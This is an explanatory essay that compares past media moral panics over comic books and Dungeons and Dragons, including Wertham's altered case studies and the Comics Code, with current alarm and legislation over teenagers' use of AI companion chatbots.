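# What past media moral panics predict about AI companion regulation

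## Moral panics, press framing and AI companions: the basic ideas

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone designs or uses for an ongoing personal relationship. Replika and Nomi offer a virtual friend or partner, and Character.AI offers fictional characters to talk to. Many people also confide in ChatGPT, a general chatbot. That use counts here too, although state laws differ on which chatbots they cover. In the United States, parents have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of their children, and several states have passed laws on companion chatbots.

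Earlier generations of American adults blamed comic books, the role-playing game Dungeons and Dragons and then video games for harming the young. The three alarms led to different rules, and one led to almost none. Many people now remember all three as moral panics, which are bursts of public alarm out of proportion to the harm. Other alarms were warranted, meaning that later evidence confirmed a harm roughly as large as people had feared. What the old cases can teach about AI companions depends a good deal on whether the current alarm is a moral panic or a warranted one.

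### How many teenagers use AI companions

Estimates run from about one in eight to three in four, and much of the spread comes from the wording of the question.

One of the high figures comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, for which Robb and Mann (2025) surveyed 1,060 American teenagers on behalf of Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media for families. They first described AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and told respondents that ChatGPT or Claude could count if they used it that way. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, a report from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) instead asked about particular uses of chatbots.

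Three newer surveys differ in scope. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) includes children as young as nine. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) combines chatbots and companions in a single figure. The polling company Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people in 16 countries outside the United States, as the journalist Matthew Gault reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

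| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | US, ages 13–17, spring 2025 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Robb and Mann | Same | Social interaction or a relationship | 33% |
| Robb and Mann | Same | Emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues | US, ages 13–17, fall 2025 | Ever got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
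| Common Sense Media | US, ages 9–17, March 2026 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | US teenagers, 2026 | Ever used an AI chatbot or companion in free time | 77% |
| Gault, on Gallup | 16 countries, ages 15–22, 2026 | Used AI as a companion | 33% |

The two American surveys from 2025 have very different headline figures, but the figure for emotional support is 12% in both. In the same year, only 9% of teenagers told Robb and Mann that they used or saw an AI companion as a friend or best friend, while 46% saw it as a tool or program. The 37% from March 2026 is equivalent to about 32% of all the children in that survey. It may reflect growth since 2025, or just a broader question put to a different age group. A reasonable current estimate is that about a third of teenagers use chatbots for some social or personal purpose,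 and a much smaller group treat them as friends.

### What makes an alarm a moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to the mods and rockers, two youth groups who fought at seaside resorts in the 1960s. In Cohen's account, a person, group or event emerges as a threat to society's values. The mass media present it in a "stylized and stereotypical fashion". Editors, bishops and politicians denounce it, experts offer diagnoses and remedies, and the authorities find some way of coping. The threat then fades from view or gets worse. The "folk devils" are the people who are blamed.

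Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, restate this model and point out that the measures often outlast the panic. That is the important part for regulation, because a law passed in a hurry can remain in force long after people have forgotten what frightened them.

Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, calls Cohen's version the British one and sets an American version beside it, from Goode and Ben-Yehuda's *Moral Panics* (2009), which first appeared in 1994. It gives five criteria. Garland, in *On the Concept of Moral Panic*, and a guide from the University of Wisconsin-Parkside Library explain them briefly, along these lines:

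- Concern: some event or practice makes people anxious. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, quotes an American parenting magazine from the early years of radio, which warned that the device "captures our children before our very eyes".
- Hostility: people turn on a culprit, as the British press did on the mods and rockers.
- Consensus: the negative reaction is broad and unified. In the American campaign over missing children in the 1980s, members of Congress, police forces and dairies that printed photographs on milk cartons all took part.
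- Disproportion: people exaggerate the threat. Some campaigners in the 1980s claimed that strangers abducted 50,000 American children a year, while a Justice Department study of 1990 estimated 200 to 300 of the most serious kidnappings by strangers.
- Volatility: the alarm rises suddenly and drops away, often when another replaces it. Fear of radio addiction was strong around 1940 and has since all but disappeared.

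Anyone with a newspaper archive and some opinion polls can check four of these. Disproportion is harder to check because it requires knowing the true harm. Garland quotes an earlier test by Stuart Hall and colleagues, who spoke of a moral panic when the media described a rise beyond what "a sober, realistic appraisal could sustain". During the alarm, there is often little evidence for making that appraisal.

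Harm from a media product is harder to measure than kidnappings, which can be counted. A researcher needs to know how often the bad outcome occurs among users, how often it occurs in the population anyway (the base rate), and whether the product accounts for the difference. The last of these is hard to establish for loneliness. In March 2026, 54% of American children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media suggests that lonely children may go to AI for support, or that heavy use may crowd out healthier ways of coping. Gallup found a similar link across its 16 countries and, as Gault reports, could not establish the direction of causation either.

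A harm can be too rare for an ordinary survey to detect but still affect enough people to justify alarm and a law. Robb and Mann argue that when half of all teenagers use AI companions regularly, harm to even a small percentage of them affects many young people. The United States has roughly 21 million people aged 13 to 17. If 52% are regular users and one in a thousand of those suffers serious harm, about 11,000 teenagers are seriously harmed. Robb and Mann's own sample included only about 550 regular users, so it would most likely contain one such teenager or none.

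Robb and Mann call the dangers of AI companions "real, serious, and well documented", and cite individual cases. Luccioni and LaCroix write that fears of isolation and of chatbots replacing human relationships are often exaggerated. Both pairs reached these conclusions without a measure of the total harm. Individual cases can show that a harm happens, but they are a poor guide to how often.

Checking particular claims instead of judging the whole alarm partly avoids the problem. Goode, who defends the concept of moral panic, points to the American scare over the drug LSD, with its "sensational anecdotes, and bogus claims". A reporter can expose a bogus claim while the alarm is still under way. But people also make bogus claims about real dangers, so a few false stories do not prove that an alarm is a panic. Some critics go further and object that people use the term "moral panic" mostly to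 dismiss those who raise concerns.

### Why the research comes late

Cohen expected the pattern to recur, writing that "More moral panics will be generated" (quoted in Open University teaching material). Orben, a psychologist, asks why the pattern recurs so reliably with new technologies and why research so rarely resolves the matter in time. She proposes a four-stage cycle to explain both.

It starts with what she calls panic creation. A technology takes up a growing share of children's free time, as radio did when the number of sets in America rose from 1.5 million in 1923 to 44 million in 1940. Many people also believe that technology drives social change by itself and that society can do little to steer it, a view called technological determinism. They then connect the new device to whatever already worries them about the young. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of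 children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film.

The next stage is political outsourcing, in which politicians fund scientists to find a remedy because they seldom know what it should be. Politicians gain from standing up to an industry on behalf of children, and some of Orben's sources add that this lets them avoid harder subjects such as inequality. Scientists have reasons to accept, since the work brings money, prestige and a chance to help.

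Orben calls the third stage wheel reinvention, and it explains why research restarts with each technology. Researchers first ask a crude question, whether the technology as a whole harms children in general. Later they distinguish between children by age and temperament, then between kinds of content, and eventually ask whether troubled children seek the technology out. By 1933, film researchers were already considering differences in age, gender and past experience. But the field has no shared theory for applying such findings to the next technology, so researchers treat it as new and return to the crude question. Research on AI companions already shows signs of this, since the loneliness figures above combine all kinds of AI use and all kinds of children.

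Orben sees one promising exception in research on "affordances", the activities that a technology makes possible. For instance, a researcher could study how teenagers are affected by a listener that is available all night and nearly always agrees. Some of the findings would also apply to the next product.

In the last stage, called "no progress", the studies are still unfinished when policymakers need them. Careful research takes years, and by then the technology has changed or become so much a part of daily life that controlling it is slow and expensive. Orben takes the idea that established technology is hard to control from David Collingridge, who wrote about it in 1980. Public attention then moves to something newer, and the cycle starts again. Orben concludes that technology policy will always be something of a gamble. She is also wary of the precautionary principle, which requires a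 company to show that its product is harmless before people may use it freely, because those who apply it tend to overlook benefits.

Orben's cycle is a good guide to when evidence will arrive but a poor guide to what it will show. She argues from historical examples, mostly of fears that now look quaint, and does not count how often alarms proved right. The four stages could also follow a justified alarm, because even if a product really were dangerous, politicians would still gain from attacking it and scientists would still start late.

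### How a news story assigns blame

Until the research is done, most people learn about a new technology from the news. A news story's frame is the cause, culprit and remedy that the reporter selects from the facts. Suppose a teenager dies after months of conversation with a chatbot. Two reporters could write fully accurate stories with different frames. One might write about a company that released an unsafe product, which suggests a lawsuit or a ban. The other might write about a family who waited months for a therapist, which suggests a need for more clinics.

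In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished between episodic and thematic news stories. An episodic story focuses on one person or event, while a thematic story covers a trend, with figures and context. Iyengar showed volunteers television news reports of both kinds and asked them who was responsible for the problem. After episodic reports on poverty, viewers tended to hold poor people responsible for their own condition, while after thematic reports they looked more to government and society. The strength of the effect varied by issue.

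It is not obvious how this applies to media alarms. The victim in these stories is usually a child, whom few readers will blame, and there is a company they can blame instead. An episodic story about a chatbot may therefore lead readers to blame the product rather than anything else in the child's life. It also gives them no information about how common such cases are.

Trend stories can also mislead. Reporting on Robb and Mann's survey in *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), Axios wrote that 72% of American teenagers "say they use AI for companionship". That figure was the share who said they had used an AI companion, broadly defined, at least once. Only 33% reported any social or relationship use, so Axios's wording made the behavior that worries people look more than twice as common as the survey found.

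Campaigners supply frames too. Sociologists use the term moral entrepreneur for a person or group that campaigns to have something seen as a threat and restricted. The term describes a role, and a moral entrepreneur may be right. In *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), Common Sense Media's press release for the survey, chief executive James Steyer spoke of "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines". Robb and Mann had found that 80% of teenage users spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and 6% spent less. In the release, the group also announced its support for a bill to ban the products for minors. On its summary page for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), the group takes a milder tone and calls for "not panic, but precaution", though it repeats its advice that nobody under 18 should use AI companions.

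### Two constitutional tests

In the United States, a rule that comes out of such a campaign may face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects speech. Judges generally apply strict scrutiny, the hardest test to pass, when a law singles out speech for its content. The government must show a compelling need and use the narrowest means of meeting it, and most laws fail. Judges typically apply intermediate scrutiny when a law burdens speech without targeting the message, as a limit on the volume of outdoor concerts does. This test is easier to pass because the government needs only an important aim and a reasonable fit between that aim and the law.

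The legal test therefore depends largely on how legislators write the rule. A content rule, which restricts what a product may say or show, will usually face strict scrutiny. A design rule, which restricts how a product works, has a better chance of facing the easier test. An example is a ban on reward schemes that keep users talking. The two kinds of rule are harder to separate for chatbots, because the product consists of conversation. A law that forbids a chatbot to claim to be human restricts both its design and what it may say. Strict scrutiny also makes the delay that Orben describes a bigger problem, since a state that has to prove a compelling need will want evidence of harm before researchers have finished their work.

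### Questions for each case

We can ask the same questions about every alarm, from comic books to chatbots. What harm did critics allege, what evidence did they have at the time, and how much of the harm proved real? How did the press tell the story, and whom did reporters blame? What law or industry code followed, and how long did it last? An industry code is a set of rules that companies adopt and enforce themselves, usually under threat of a law.

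## Comic books: a Senate hearing and an industry code that lasted 57 years

The modern comic book dates from the mid-1930s. Monthly circulation in the United States reached 68 million by 1953, four times the 1940 figure, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955). Most copies cost ten cents, and roughly a fifth to a quarter of them were crime or horror stories. Market surveys of the time found that more than 90% of American children read comics, according to *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*, a University of Illinois News Bureau article about the comics historian Carol Tilley. That figure is important for judging the evidence against comics.

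### From an editorial to a Senate hearing

The first critics worried mainly about taste. On May 8, 1940, the children's author Sterling North attacked comics in the *Chicago Daily News* as "A National Disgrace". *The Anti-Comics Backlash in the Press and the Academy*, part of A Crisis of Innocence, an online archive on the comics scare, quotes him comparing them to a "hypodermic injection of sex and murder". He recommended classic children's literature instead. The archive reports that readers wanted so many reprints of his article that the newspaper's printers could not keep up. Another early critic, James Frank Vlamos, feared that superheroes would teach children to admire a strong man above the law.

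After the war, critics shifted to blaming comics for juvenile crime. The best known was Fredric Wertham, a German-born psychiatrist who treated young offenders in New York. In 1948 he made his case in *Collier's* and the *Saturday Review of Literature*. According to the New England Historical Society's *When Connecticut Went in for Comic Book Burning*, he became convinced that comics caused delinquency after noticing that the delinquent children at his Harlem clinic all read them.

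That autumn an eighth grader named David Mace burned a pile of comics behind his school in Spencer, West Virginia. More than 600 people watched, and some of the children cried. Mace gave a speech that his teacher had helped him write, as Jesse Singal recounts in a review of David Hajdu's history *The Ten-Cent Plague* (2008). The Associated Press covered the fire, and pupils at a Catholic school in Binghamton, New York, then collected and burned 2,000 comics. Mental Floss attributes a string of copycat burnings to the publicity. But according to A Crisis of Innocence's *Anti-Comics Campaigns*, burnings were not very common, and newspapers over-reported them because they made such a spectacle.

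In 1950 Senator Estes Kefauver, who was then investigating organized crime, sent a questionnaire about delinquency and crime comics to 64 public officials, eight child guidance experts and ten comic book publishers, according to a history published by Comics Forum (2013). Most of those who answered saw no direct connection between the two, and Kefauver dropped the matter.

Concern about comics returned in 1953, when the Senate created a subcommittee on juvenile delinquency and parents sent it many letters about comics, films, radio and television. The subcommittee started with comics. In the spring of 1954 Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, his book against comics, and on April 21 the senators opened three days of hearings in New York. Radio stations carried the April sessions nationally and television showed at least part of them, according to A Crisis of Innocence's *Senate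 Subcommittee Hearings on Comics and Juvenile Delinquency*.

Wertham testified on the first afternoon and told the senators, "I think Hitler was a beginner compared to the comic-book industry" (quoted from the record in Hastings, 2022, *The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954*). The next witness was William Gaines, publisher of Entertaining Comics (EC), who had asked to appear and took credit for inventing the horror comic.

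Gaines, in *Testimony of William M. Gaines, Publisher, Entertaining Comics Group, New York, N.Y*, argued that delinquency came from a child's real surroundings and not from fiction. He read out that day's newspaper headlines, which were full of killings, and asked why anyone would ban crime from comics and leave it in the papers. The weak point in his position was his pride in stories he had published against racial prejudice, which he believed had done some good. Herbert Beaser, a lawyer for the subcommittee, asked why a comic could teach tolerance but not violence. Gaines replied that the captions in the tolerance stories spelled out a message, while the horror stories had none. He also said that he tested stories on friends' children to learn whether they enjoyed them and guessed the ending, but he had never tested for harm.

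Gaines then said that his only limit was good taste. Kefauver held up an EC cover showing a man with a bloody ax and a woman's severed head, and asked whether he thought it was in good taste. "Yes, sir; I do, for the cover of a horror comic", Gaines answered. He explained that a cover in bad taste might show the head held a little higher, so that readers could see blood dripping from the neck.

The next morning the *New York Times* ran a front-page story by Peter Kihss, *No Harm In Horror, Comics Issuer Says* (Kihss, 1954). Reporters went on quoting the exchange for months. Later in 1954, Time's *Horror on the Newsstands* reported that Gaines insisted the cover was "in good taste", but left out the words "for the cover of a horror comic". The omission turned a claim about the standards of a genre into an absurd one. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center credits this one cover with turning public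 opinion against the publishers.

Newspapers across the country reported burglaries, murders and even the theft of a plane as crimes supposedly inspired by comics. They blamed the publishers and presented a cleanup as the remedy. Some papers also campaigned against crime and horror comics. The *Houston Chronicle* ran front-page editorials before the city council banned them, and the *Hartford Courant* led a drive to clear them from local newsstands.

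### Wertham's evidence and what Tilley found

Wertham argued that crime comics harmed normal children most, by tempting them to imitate what they read. He blamed comics for a large share of delinquency but did not claim they were its only cause. His definition of a crime comic was broad enough to include Superman and even cartoon animals that hit each other on the head.

Fredric Wertham's evidence consisted of case studies, mostly from two clinics and a hospital where he or his colleagues worked. He said he had studied thousands of children and compared delinquents with others, but he never published the figures or described the comparison groups. His book, *Seduction of the Innocent*, has no citations or bibliography.

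As early as 1949, the sociologist Frederic Thrasher objected that Wertham relied on a selected group of extreme cases, and wrote that nobody had produced acceptable evidence that comics did or did not affect delinquency. Wertham's evidence also had a base-rate problem. If more than nine in ten American children read comics, then nearly all the children at a clinic for delinquents will be comics readers, whether or not comics do any harm. The *New York Times* still praised Wertham's book, and the National Education Association chose it as book of the year.

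Wertham died in 1981, but outsiders could not check his case studies against his notes until 2010, when the Library of Congress opened his papers widely to researchers. Tilley went there that year to look for letters from librarians. She began to recognize children from the book in the clinical files, but their quotations in the book did not match the files. She published her comparison in the journal *Information & Culture* as "Seducing the Innocent" (Tilley 2012).

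Wertham changed children's ages, edited and rearranged their words, and left out other likely causes of their troubles. A 15-year-old called Carlisle talked about a crime comic in counseling, and Wertham divided his remarks among what appear to be five boys. Wertham said that 13-year-old Dorothy often skipped school because she admired the comic book heroine Sheena. He did not mention that Dorothy had a reading disability, belonged to a gang and had run away from home. He had never met her; she was a patient of his colleague Hilde Mosse.

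Wertham's published account of a boy named Richard differs greatly from the case file. In the book he is "Gerald", an 11-year-old who steals from shops with older boys. When two policemen follow them one night, Gerald turns and shoots at one with an air gun, and the police charge him with armed assault. Wertham added that the boy had learned contempt for the law from comics.

For *Comic book readers at the center of Fredric Wertham´s lies*, Tilley (2019) went back to the notes. Richard, who was 12, was one of eight boys out that night, and a boy called Paul fired the gun. Richard did not own a gun, though he said he would like to. The police arrested the whole group at school the next day. Mosse treated Richard over three years, and comics take up only a small part of his file. His favorite was Captain Marvel, an ordinary boy who turns into a powerful man and fights criminals. The file also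 records that older boys had assaulted Richard when he was eight. Tilley suspects, but has no proof, that the comics gave him some hope. Wertham's readers had no chance to consider that possibility.

Tilley describes two other children in the same lecture, Ralph and Vivian, and all three children are younger in the book than in their files. Three cases don't prove a policy, but each change made the child seem more innocent and the comics more sinister.

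The fraud does not prove that comics were harmless. Tilley writes in an essay for Boing Boing that some of Wertham's evidence was unaltered. Carlisle did say that a comic had taught him about burglary and holdups, but he also said, in a passage Wertham left out, that he had learned about robbery from films.

Wertham was also more admirable than his role in this story suggests. He helped found the Lafargue Clinic in Harlem, which offered cheap psychiatric care to people most clinics ignored, many of them Black. He testified about the psychological damage of school segregation in a Delaware case that the Supreme Court later decided as part of *Brown v. Board of Education*. He opposed outright censorship and wanted a law to stop shops from selling crime comics to younger children.

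Wertham also had good reason to complain about racist imagery. The senators heard about an American comic called *Mongol Blood-Suckers*, in which yellow-skinned tribesmen raid hospitals in Korea to drink the plasma. Chester Bowles, a former ambassador to India, wrote that Communist propagandists could hardly have done better at persuading Indians that Americans were racist. But Wertham was careless here too. At the hearing he cited slurs against Mexicans in an EC comic as an example of how comics preached intolerance. Gaines answered angrily that the story attacked prejudice and mob violence, and that Wertham must have read it.

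### What the subcommittee concluded

The subcommittee, by then chaired by Kefauver, reported in March 1955. Its findings on delinquency were more cautious than the publicity had been. The senators wrote that most experts thought crime and horror comics were unlikely to make a well-adjusted child delinquent. There was "substantial, although not unanimous" agreement that the comics might harm emotionally disturbed children and children who were already delinquent. Such children might find "suggestion, support, and sanction" in them. The senators also took seriously the possibility that heavy comics reading was a symptom of a child's troubles rather than a cause. They called for research that followed the same children over several years.

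However, the senators did not propose to wait for the research. They wrote that the country could not afford the "calculated risk" of supplying these comics to children in bulk, and that publishers should remove anything potentially harmful, not just material proven harmful. This is the precautionary principle that Orben distrusts, and by following it the senators could recommend the same remedy whatever the research might find.

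The subcommittee "flatly" rejected government censorship and called on the industry to police itself. It threatened that if self-regulation failed, "other ways and means must — and will — be found". The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center summarizes the report as finding "some correlation" between comics and delinquency, but this overstates the evidence, because the subcommittee had collected opinions and measured nothing.

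### How the Comics Code worked

The industry had already tried a code in 1948, when a publishers' association adopted six rules and a seal of approval. Only 12 publishers joined, and they accounted for about a third of all comics. Dell, a leading publisher of children's titles, stayed out because it did not want to share a seal with crime publishers. By 1950 the association had stopped reviewing comics in advance, but some members kept printing the seal, and the senators saw gruesome comics that carried it.

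The second attempt was much stronger. In the fall of 1954 a new trade body, the Comics Magazine Association of America, hired Charles Murphy, a New York magistrate, on a budget of $100,000 a year. It said that it represented 90% of the industry. On October 26 it adopted a code of 41 rules for stories and advertisements, covering far more than gore:

- No comic could use "horror" or "terror" in its title or show vampires, werewolves, ghouls or the walking dead.
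- Good had to defeat evil in every story, and no story could create sympathy for a criminal.
- Police officers, judges and government officials could not appear in a way that encouraged disrespect for authority.
- Writers could not present divorce as desirable, and love stories had to emphasize "the sanctity of marriage".
- Publishers could not carry advertisements for knives, fireworks, gambling equipment or books about sex.

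Another clause banned anything "contrary to the spirit and intent of the Code", which gave Murphy wide discretion. His staff checked each comic before it went to the printer, and those that passed could carry a seal on the cover. Hastings reports that Murphy had ordered changes to 5,656 drawings by the end of December. Murphy said a quarter of them involved toning down "feminine curves".

No law required the seal. The Code worked because publishers depended on just 13 national distributors, who often advanced them money, and on about 1,350 wholesale outlets that made up the bundles for newsstands. After months of bad publicity, many wholesalers would not handle a comic without the seal, so a publisher that refused to join had trouble selling anything. Dell again stayed out, and was able to because its reputation served the same purpose as the seal.

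EC could not sell its comics without the seal. Gaines had dropped his horror comics in September 1954, before Murphy had written any rules, and started a milder line that did not carry it. Wholesalers returned bundles unopened, so he joined the association. His last fight with it was over "Judgment Day", a science fiction story that EC had first published in 1953. In the story, an astronaut from Earth visits a planet where orange robots keep blue robots in inferior jobs and housing, and he decides that the planet is not ready to join the galactic republic. He removes his helmet in the last panel, which shows that he is Black.

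Gaines wanted to reprint the story after Murphy's office rejected another one. According to later accounts by Gaines and his editor, Al Feldstein, Murphy said the astronaut could not be Black. The Code did not prohibit Black heroes, and one of its rules banned attacks on racial groups. Gaines threatened to go to the press, and the story ran unchanged in EC's last comic book, dated early 1956. Gaines kept *Mad*, which he had already turned into a magazine, a format the Code did not cover.

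Hajdu puts the number of comic book titles at about 650 in 1954 and 250 in 1956. The Code cannot account for all of that drop, because television was also spreading quickly. As early as 1951, the stepmother of Vivian, a child in Wertham's files, said the girl read fewer comics now that she had television. The loss of crime and horror comics is easier to attribute to the Code. In *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics*, the CBLDF, a group that defends comics against censorship, blames the Code for all but destroying both genres.

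The industry first loosened the rules substantially in 1971. Comics could again include vampires and werewolves if writers treated them as classic literature had, and could show a corrupt official if he was an exception and was punished. That same year, at the request of a federal health agency, Marvel produced a Spider-Man story warning children against drugs. Although the Code was meant to protect children, its administrators refused the story the seal because it depicted drugs at all. Marvel published it anyway, it sold well, and the association soon allowed drug stories that condemned drug use.

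Another revision followed in 1989, but by then many readers bought their comics in specialist shops, which did not require the seal. Marvel left the system in 2001, and DC and Archie, the last major users, left in 2011. The Code had lasted about half a century longer than the alarm over comics. It ended when it no longer helped anyone sell comics, without intervention by a legislature or court.

### The laws in three countries

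Governments also tried to restrict comics directly, with much less effect.

| Law | What it banned | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| New York State's law on crime publications | Selling publications made up mainly of stories of bloodshed, lust or crime, to anyone | The US Supreme Court struck it down in 1948 |
| Canada's amendment to its Criminal Code, 1949 | Printing, publishing or selling crime comics | Parliament repealed it in 2018 |
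| Britain's Children and Young Persons (Harmful Publications) Act, 1955 | Publishing or selling picture stories of crime, cruelty or horror that would tend to corrupt a child | Still in force, with very few prosecutions |
| Los Angeles County's ordinance | Selling or circulating crime comics to anyone under 18 | The California Supreme Court struck it down in 1959 |

The New York case, *Winters v. New York*, concerned a bookseller who stocked true-crime magazines, not comics. The state's courts had read the law as a ban on grouping crime stories together in a way that incited crime. The Supreme Court found this too vague because a bookseller could not tell in advance which magazines were illegal. Justice Stanley Reed saw nothing of value in the magazines but wrote that they were as entitled to protection as "the best of literature".

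After that decision, many states debated bills against comics but did not enact them, according to History Matters' *Violent Death in Every Form Imaginable*. Governor Thomas Dewey of New York vetoed one as unconstitutional. Cities still pursued their own laws and met the same difficulty. In Oklahoma City, some council members warned that their ordinance was loose enough to ban Edgar Allan Poe. The ACLU's *Censorship of Comic Books* (1955) argued against such laws on civil liberties grounds.

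A court had already struck down one Los Angeles County ordinance by 1954. A later ordinance carried up to six months in jail and a $500 fine, but applied only to sales to minors. In *Katzev v. County of Los Angeles* (McComb, 1959), the court held that it violated several First Amendment principles despite this limit (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *Katzev v. County of Los Angeles (Cal.) (1959)*).

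Several states did pass laws in 1955. Connecticut banned the sale of crime and horror comics to anyone under 18. California outlawed tie-in sales of horror comics, the alleged practice of refusing to supply a newsdealer with popular magazines unless he also took the horror comics. New York, New Jersey and Idaho already had tie-in laws. Tie-in laws regulated a business practice rather than the content of the comics, so they were easier to defend constitutionally. A ban like Connecticut's would have to pass strict scrutiny today.

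Canada's law against crime comics worked badly even though the country had no First Amendment. Parliament passed it after two boys in British Columbia shot a man dead in 1948 and officials learned that both were heavy readers of crime comics. E. Davie Fulton, the member of Parliament behind the law, told the American senators that crime comics almost vanished within a year or so and magazines about sex took their place on the newsstands. Then the crime comics came back, along with horror comics. Most of the publishers were in the United States, where Canadian prosecutors could not reach them, customs officers did not want to act as censors, and the public had stopped watching the newsstands. The offense stayed in the Criminal Code for another 64 years after Fulton's testimony, until Parliament removed it along with other obsolete crimes.

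Britain's campaign against what MPs called American-style comics produced the only one of the four laws still in force. Prosecutions under it in England and Wales need the Attorney General's consent, which partly explains why it is so rarely used. It probably had some effect as a warning to publishers in 1955, though the supply from America was also shrinking by then.

In the United States, the industry code could impose restrictions that legislatures could not, because the First Amendment limits the government and not trade associations. The code banned werewolves, for example. But the association acted under a threat from senators who had just declared their opposition to censorship. Because no statute imposed the rules, no judge ever had to decide whether the evidence of harm justified them.

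### Which harms were real

No good evidence ever emerged for the central charge, that comics turned ordinary children into criminals. The long-term studies the senators wanted did not arrive in time to affect the Code. Juvenile court caseloads kept rising through the later 1950s, after crime and horror comics had largely gone. This is a crude test, because the number of teenagers and police practices were changing too. But if these comics had been a major cause of delinquency, their disappearance should have had some visible effect on the caseloads.

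The narrower charge, that comics gave ideas to children who were already in trouble, is plausible, and a few real cases support it, including Carlisle's. One witness described children in institutions who had hurt themselves jumping from high places to fly like their heroes. But the psychiatrist Lauretta Bender, who made Superman capes with her young patients, had seen no injury worse than bumps. Nobody knows how common either kind of imitation was. The racist drawings were real, but nobody measured their effect on readers.

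The best-documented harm came from the advertisements. Advertisers in comics sold throwing daggers, a hunting crossbow and a .22-caliber automatic by mail, with no real check on the buyer's age. They also sold a slimming gum that contained a little powdered seaweed and had no proven effect. Some firms passed on the names of children who had written in. Samuel Roth, a dealer in sexual literature, bought a list of 136,567 names and addresses, many of them from correspondence with comic book readers. Children as young as nine received advertisements for sexual literature. The 1954 Code dealt with much of the advertising. The senators referred the mailing lists to the Attorney General and the Postmaster General, and asked why nobody had acted already.

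## Dungeons and Dragons: heavy coverage and almost no regulation

Tactical Studies Rules (TSR), a company in Lake Geneva, Wisconsin, began selling Dungeons and Dragons in 1974. The game has rule books and dice but no board. One player, the Dungeon Master, describes a place full of monsters, traps and treasure. The other players say what their characters do and roll dice to see whether it works. By 1984, about three million American teenagers were playing.

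Most news coverage of the game was hostile. In *The Attacks on Role-Playing Games* (1994), Cardwell counted 111 stories on role-playing games that the Associated Press and United Press International carried between 1979 and 1992. Cardwell classified 80 as mostly hostile, three as mostly favorable, and the rest as neutral or mixed. Cardwell campaigned for the games, and a neutral reader might have classified some stories differently, but hardly enough to close that gap. The total is only about eight stories a year, but many newspapers could print each one.

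### The missing student

James Dallas Egbert III, a 16-year-old student at Michigan State University, disappeared on August 15, 1979. His family hired William Dear, a Texas private detective, who heard that students played a version of Dungeons and Dragons in the steam tunnels under the campus. On September 2, Dear told a press conference that Egbert had been playing there. The National Library of Scotland's *How a game of make-believe became a youth crisis in America* quotes a Dallas newspaper story from the search, in which a campus police captain guessed that Egbert was still playing and that "we're pawns in this game".

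Dear found Egbert in Louisiana on September 13. Egbert had been deeply depressed and had gone into the tunnels to end his life, but he survived and fled. He had started university at 14, had epilepsy and used drugs. He was under pressure over his grades, and his parents had not accepted that he was gay. He told Dear about his depression and sexuality, and Dear agreed to keep both secret. Egbert died by suicide the next year.

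Dear's promise was decent, but it meant that the public heard a theory about a game and did not learn the real reasons until the mid-1980s, when Dear published them in a book about the case. Accounts still differ on how much Egbert played. Cardwell, relying on Dear's book, writes that searchers found no game materials in Egbert's room and nobody who had played with him. The National Library of Scotland says he played with other students, including in the tunnels. Even if he did play, the game does not explain why he ran away.

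Rona Jaffe's best-selling novel *Mazes and Monsters* (1981) had already fictionalized the story by the time Dear's book came out. It follows a college student who comes to believe that he is his character in a fantasy game. CBS broadcast a film version starring Tom Hanks in 1982. In a 1985 press release, the psychiatrist Thomas Radecki, a leading critic of Dungeons and Dragons, called the novel an "investigative book" and quoted a letter from its fictional student newspaper as real testimony.

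Reporters also kept repeating the original theory. In January 1985 the newspaper story *Fantasy Game Turns Into Deadly Reality* described Egbert as a student who had been playing in the tunnels, though it also reported that no scientific study linked the game to violence or suicide. That July O'Connor (1985) wrote in the *Chicago Sun-Times* that Egbert had disappeared after playing. By then Dear was a recognized authority, and O'Connor reported that a district attorney had met with him after two teenagers died and investigators found books from a different role-playing game near them.

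### Patricia Pulling's campaign

Irving "Bink" Pulling II, a 16-year-old from Virginia, died by suicide on June 9, 1982. He had played Dungeons and Dragons at school, in a program for gifted pupils. His mother, Patricia Pulling, came to believe that he died because another player had put a curse on his character that day. According to Cardwell, classmates who had been at the game denied there was any curse.

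Pulling and her husband sued the school's principal for $1 million. *Dungeons and Dragons*, an article from the time, reported their allegation that he was negligent in allowing the game and knew of its dangers. The court threw the case out in October 1983. The National Library of Scotland also mentions a failed suit against TSR.

Pulling was both a moral entrepreneur and a bereaved mother who wanted an explanation. In 1983 she founded Bothered About Dungeons and Dragons (BADD). BADD claimed in one pamphlet, which *I Can Almost See the Orcas Coming After Me* quotes and mocks, that young people became "one with" their characters and that a player whose character died might become depressed, violent or suicidal. Groups like BADD lobbied schools, libraries and community centers to ban the game, according to Czerwonka's history thesis.

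Her main ally was Radecki, who ran the National Coalition on Television Violence. In January 1985 the two groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to require warnings on the game. Scheele reports in *Press Release from Washington* that they wanted the warnings on every Dungeons and Dragons book, plus advertisements telling the public about the game's "deadly effects".

The petitioners submitted nine cases as evidence. Cardwell found that one had no name, date or place, and another was an accident. Three involved children of BADD members, and in three more the parents said the game had nothing to do with the death. The Federal Trade Commission handles misleading advertising, so it passed the petition to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which deals with dangerous products. That agency eventually rejected the petition because it did not find a close enough connection between the game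 and the deaths.

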